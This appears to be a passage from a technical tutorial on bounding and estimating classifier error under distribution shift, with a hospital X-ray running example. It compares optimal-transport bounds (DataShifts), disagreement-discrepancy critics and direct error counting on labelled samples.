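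In Colored MNIST, a stable predictor can have a higher test error than one that uses an unstable relation. Colour indicates the wrong label for 90% of images in the test domain, so reversing the colour rule gives an error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for predicting from the digit. Following the colour and reversing it give different predictions on every image, and by the earlier formula for comparing two candidates, only 10 test labels are needed to choose between them with 95% confidence. If no labels or informative metadata are available, the digit is the safer choice, since following the colour would give an error of 0.90.

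## Estimating a bound from samples

The earlier bounds on target error have two practical problems. Each contains a term that needs target labels, and the terms that compare label probabilities at the same value are undefined where the source has no data. Chen and Xia fix the second problem but still need target labels, so they assume the second hospital has some labelled X-rays. Their bound can be estimated entirely from samples. Other researchers use only unlabelled target data and add an assumption. A simpler alternative to both approaches is to label some target X-rays and count the head's mistakes.

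### Matching points across domains

*Optimal transport* finds the way to turn one probability distribution into another that minimizes the sum of each amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The solution is a *matching*, which specifies how much probability goes from each source point to each target point. The *entropic* version adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the matching and one that pairs points at random, so a larger β gives a more spread-out matching.

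Chen and Xia use one matching to measure two shifts:

- S_X, the input shift, is the average distance between matched points plus the penalty.
- S_Y, the conditional label shift, is the average distance between the source label distribution at a source point and the target label distribution at the point matched to it. With two labels, the distance for one pair is the difference between the two probabilities of disease.

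They then scale the shifts by *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. L_h is the constant of the head. The loss has two constants, L_out for changes in the head's output and L_lab for changes in the label. For every head h,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + L_h · L_out · S_X + L_lab · S_Y

The proof builds pairs of labelled examples:

1. Match the source points to the target points.
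2. For each matched pair of points, match their labels as cheaply as possible. Every labelled source example now has a labelled target partner.
3. Within a pair, the loss can change by at most L_h · L_out times the distance between the points plus L_lab times the distance between the labels. Averaging over the pairs gives the bound. The penalty is never negative, so including it keeps the bound valid.

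For the absolute loss |y − h(z)|, L_lab and L_out are both 1, and if the head outputs only 0 or 1, the average loss is the error rate. The constants are much larger for log loss. If the head keeps its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L_lab is 6.6 bits and L_out is 144 bits per unit of probability, so even a small input shift would make the bound useless.

### Why the bound needs no shared support

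A matching pairs only points that occur in the source with points that occur in the target, so the bound uses each domain's label probabilities only at points where that domain has data.

Suppose again that 10% of the second hospital's X-rays show a device absent from the first hospital's X-rays, that the coarse encoder maps them to C, and that they all have label 1. The other target frequencies shrink in proportion, and different codes are at distance 1. The matching pairs C with source X-rays at A, where the probability of disease is 0.95, so C adds 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 to S_Y. The head's prediction at C affects the bound through L_h. If the head predicts disease everywhere, L_h is 0, the bound is 0.41 and the true error is 0.40. If it predicts no disease at C, L_h is 1, the bound is 0.85 and the true error is 0.50.

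The entropy penalty also removes ties between matchings. Suppose the source has two equally likely points, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, and the target has two equally likely points, 1 with label 1 and 2 with label 0. Moving each source point one step to the right has the same transport cost as leaving 1 in place and moving 0 to 2. The first matching pairs only opposite labels, so S_Y is 1, while the second pairs only equal labels, so S_Y is 0. With any β above zero, random pairing is the unique best matching, and S_Y is 0.5.

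### A bound that prefers the worse encoder

With distance 1 between different codes, absolute loss and no entropy penalty, the toy case gives these values for each encoder's best source head:

| | Constant | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Input shift S_X | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head's constant L_h | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label shift S_Y | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.326 |
| Bound | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
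| True target error | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The bound is exact for the coarse encoder (0.12 + 0 + 0.32 = 0.44) and far too high for the fine one (0.04 + 0.40 + 0.326 = 0.766). Anyone choosing an encoder by its bound would pick the one that can't tell disease from an implant, or even the one that ignores the X-ray.

The fine encoder gets a worse bound because the bound adds two changes that cancel in the loss. The matching moves 34% of the X-rays from a to b2. For these X-rays, the probability of disease falls from 0.95 to 0 and the head's output falls from 1 to 0, so the loss drops from 0.05 to 0. The bound instead adds 1 for the change in output and 0.95 for the change in label, which contributes 0.34 × 1.95 = 0.66 even though the head correctly follows the labels.

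The coarse encoder's head predicts disease everywhere, so L_h is 0 and the input shift adds no error. The head's output is constant and can't compensate for a change in the labels, so all of S_Y becomes real error.

No input's label probabilities changed, so the fine encoder's S_Y of 0.326 comes entirely from comparing different inputs. Rescaling the representation wouldn't help, because doubling every distance doubles S_X and halves L_h, which leaves their product unchanged.

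The bound reveals some failures that can't be detected from unlabelled data. In the interval example, where alignment reversed the labels, each point is matched with an identical point of the opposite label. S_Y and the bound are therefore both 1, and so is the true error.

### The DataShifts algorithm

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, takes labelled samples from both domains, the Lipschitz constants and the source error.

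1. Estimate S_X from the inputs or representations of the two samples.
2. Find the best matching between the samples, and average the distance between the labels of matched examples to estimate S_Y.
3. Multiply by the constants and add the source error.

The obvious estimate for step 1, the transport cost between the two samples, is much too large in high dimensions. Even when both samples come from the same distribution, few points in one lie close to points in the other, so the estimate has a bias that shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions. With d = 70, halving the bias takes about 10²¹ times as many examples.

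The debiased estimate splits each sample in half. It averages the squared distances between source and target halves, subtracts half the squared distance between the two source halves and half the squared distance between the two target halves, and takes the square root. The subtracted terms reflect only sampling noise, since the two halves of one sample come from the same distribution. In a test with 70-dimensional normal distributions, the estimate stayed close to the true distance.

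Chen and Xia also prove that both estimates concentrate around their limits, but only above a sample size that they don't state. One lemma in the proofs requires this size to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d+2) for an error of ε in d dimensions. For 128 dimensions and an error of 0.5, that factor exceeds 10³⁹, so the theorem is of little use for samples of realistic size.

Label noise inflates the estimate in step 2, because the algorithm compares single labels instead of label distributions. Two X-rays at A each have a 0.95 probability of disease, but their labels differ 9.5% of the time. For the coarse encoder in the toy case, the estimate of S_Y would approach 0.418 instead of 0.32, which would raise the bound from 0.44 to 0.54. In Chen and Xia's test, where the true shift was 1, label noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 5 produced biases of 0.14, 0.49 and 4.73.

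The linear head is convenient because its Lipschitz constant, L_h, has a formula. For a softmax over classes, L_h is half the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, when changes in the output are measured by the sum of absolute differences. Large networks are harder to analyse, which is one reason to apply the bound to a representation and its head.

### Enzymes, coloured digits and pictures

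The task in the first experiment was to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, using 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. The 60 families with the smallest error before the test formed the source, and each of the other 120 was a separate target. The head was a small network on 20 input features. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the true errors, and label shift accounted for much of their size. This is the most impressive of the three results because it covers 120 real domains. It also suggests that more input alignment would not have helped the many teams that failed at this task.

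On Colored MNIST and PACS, Chen and Xia applied the method to the representations learned by pooled training and by two methods that reduce input shift. They computed the bound at checkpoints throughout training.

On Colored MNIST, the bound followed the test error closely because it equals the true error for the two extreme predictors. If the representation keeps only the colour, the source error is 0.15 and S_Y is 0.75, so the bound is 0.90. If it keeps only the digit, the bound is 0.25. Label noise would raise the estimates to 0.93 for colour and 0.63 for the digit, so the digit's would still be lower. Unlike with the fine encoder, the representations here have the same distribution in every domain, so the matching compares samples with similar representations.

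The bound was much looser on PACS, where the representation has 2,048 dimensions and there are seven kinds of object. It still rose and fell with the test error within each run, so it might be useful for comparing checkpoints, but its value gives little information about how many mistakes the network makes.

Computing these bounds required labels from the target domain, and the same labels gave the true errors in the plots. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), the first version of the paper, claimed "accurate pre-deployment error prediction", which oversells a method that needs target labels.

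### Using the worst plausible labelling rule

The hospital may have no target labels at all. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the fixed head h that someone wants to deploy. For any other head h′, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

Δ(h, h′) = dis_T(h, h′) − dis_S(h, h′)

If one true rule y* gives every input its label in both domains, then R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. Nobody knows y*, so they train a *critic*, a head that agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

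R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where hats mark held-out estimates and n_S and n_T are the sample sizes. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, it is 0.107.

The classic distance takes the worst case over all pairs of heads. This one fixes h and searches over one critic, so it is smaller and easier to compute. The procedure is:

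1. Freeze the encoder and record the predictions of h on both domains.
2. Train a linear critic with two losses, one that rewards agreement with h on source inputs and one that rewards disagreement on target inputs.
3. Repeat with several initialisations and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add its discrepancy, the source error and the sampling term.

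Rosenfeld and Garg restrict critics to linear ones because refitting a last layer often recovers most of the lost accuracy in a new domain, which suggests that a linear function of the features comes close to the true rule. They also argue that labels in a new domain aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier, which seems right for most shifts. But they admit that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling terms, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

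They tested it on 11 image benchmarks, using networks trained in several ways. The table separates networks trained adversarially to align the domains from the others. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the prediction. The two confidence-based rows show methods that estimate accuracy from the network's own confidence.

| Method | Mean absolute error, other networks | Coverage | Mean absolute error, aligned networks | Coverage |
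|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% | 0.108 | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on the head's output scores | 0.150 | 99% | 0.094 | 75% |

The confidence-based estimates are closer on average but usually too optimistic, which is the more dangerous error in a hospital. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this to their reliance on the evaluated model, whose predictions become biased under shift, and adds evidence from a separate foundation model. Amoukou and colleagues instead reweight the source to match chosen averages of the target. Their method also gives an estimate rather than a bound, and it misses a conditional label shift like the one at B.

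Coverage drops for aligned networks because adversarial training makes domain classifiers fail. A critic with discrepancy Δ is also a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so this training also lowers the discrepancy of critics that would otherwise reveal a bad head. For the constant encoder, every critic's discrepancy is 0, and the bound of 0.12 is far below the true error of 0.44. In the square with two projections, a critic on the horizontal coordinate also has discrepancy 0, so the bound is 0 for a head that is always wrong.

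With unrestricted critics, the bound is 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52 for the coarse encoder and 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 for the fine encoder. The bounds rank the encoders correctly, but only because the source errors differ.

### Better critics

Where the domains overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with h on similar inputs. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) removes this conflict by weighting each target example's disagreement by a domain classifier's probability that the example comes from the target. For the fine encoder, this weight is 0.6 at b1, and the critic no longer gains by disagreeing there. It disagrees only at b2, which lowers its discrepancy from 0.40 to 0.34 and the bound to 0.38.

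On the benchmarks, the average error of the score-based bound fell from 0.153 to 0.119 for networks that hadn't been aligned, and coverage fell from 99% to 93%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the failures in coverage come from overestimating the overlap. Their method also assumes that, in the overlap region, h is wrong no more often on the target than on the source. The coarse encoder breaks this assumption at B, where h's error rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

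The critic's training loss can also be at fault. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, a critic that perfectly minimises the earlier losses may still miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, for example, compares the score of h's class with the average score of the other classes. If h's class scores 0 and the other two score 3 and −9, the critic already disagrees with h, but the loss is still about 3.05 because the other two scores average −3.

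Marchant and colleagues use −ln(1 − p) instead, where p is the critic's probability for h's class. In the same case this loss is about 0.05. It gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network, but the bounds still failed more often than guaranteed when δ was small. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two losses are equivalent.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses the same idea to detect harmful shifts after deployment, monitoring disagreement without needing the training data. Under its assumptions, the method rarely flags harmless shifts and reliably detects harmful ones, though its detection rates varied noticeably between runs. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) studies predictors that output a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. It uses unlabelled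 target data to bound how far the actual frequency can differ from the chosen one, but the bound may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift.

### Counting mistakes on 100 labelled X-rays

For a head fixed in advance and n randomly chosen target X-rays with labels, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.136, or about 0.14. It requires no assumption about the source, the encoder, the support or the labelling rule.

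| Method | Target data needed | Constant | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Xia's bound | Labelled | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Critic, unrestricted | Unlabelled | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Critic, weighted for overlap | Unlabelled | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Typical count on 100 X-rays | Labelled | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.02 ± 0.14 |
| True error | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The first three rows leave out sampling error. An exact binomial calculation gives even tighter bounds. For 2 mistakes in 100, the 95% interval is 0.2% to 7%, and for 44 in 100 it is 34% to 54%.

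Chen and Xia's bound doesn't reduce the number of target labels needed. Even with unlimited source data and a fixed matching, each of 100 target labels has a hundredth of the weight in S_Y, so the same kind of inequality gives a margin of 0.14 on that term alone. The biases and the loose constants add to that margin.

A random sample of 100 patients is less informative about one class, because only some of them belong to it. At the second hospital it would include about 56 diseased patients, enough to estimate the sensitivity to within 0.18. If only 5% of patients had the disease, it would include about five, and the margin would be 0.61. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, which can succeed overall without succeeding in each class. It adds that under unrestricted shift, a labelled audit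 can certify the class thresholds but unlabelled inputs can't. Sampling a set number of patients from each class avoids these small samples if records already show who has the disease.

Unlabelled X-rays can make estimates from the same number of labels more precise. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a labelled sample with model predictions on a larger unlabelled sample to estimate the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUROC. The gain in precision depends on how accurate the predictions are.

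### Choosing a method and reporting the result

If a radiologist needs three minutes per X-ray, labeling 100 takes five hours. A hospital that can spare that time should count the model's mistakes on those X-rays before working on any bound.

Critics are useful when labels are slow or expensive to get, for example because the diagnosis depends on a biopsy or a year of follow-up. They can also help a company that serves 50 hospitals decide which one to audit first. A high bound doesn't mean the head is bad, as the fine encoder's 0.44 illustrates. A low bound is reassuring only if the labelling rule is the same in both domains and the encoder wasn't trained to align them.

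DataShifts is worth running when the target labels already exist and the question is why the error differs across many domains, as with the enzymes. S_X and S_Y also don't depend on the head, so they cover any number of heads on the same encoder, which is an advantage over counting errors. The advantage is small here, because with 100 candidate heads and the same 100 labels, the margin for counting only grows from 0.14 to 0.20.

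A report that measures the error directly should give the number of mistakes and labels, the confidence interval, how the hospital sampled the patients, and whether anyone used those labels to choose the head or its threshold. If so, the hospital needs new labels for the final error estimate. The report should list errors for diseased and healthy patients in separate rows.

A report of a critic's bound should state the assumption next to the number, as in "The error is at most 0.52, assuming that the true labelling rule gives no larger discrepancy than the best critic we found." It should also give δ, both sample sizes, the features the critic used and whether training had aligned them. A report of a DataShifts bound should list the source error, S_X, S_Y and the constants separately, and give the measured target error beside the bound.
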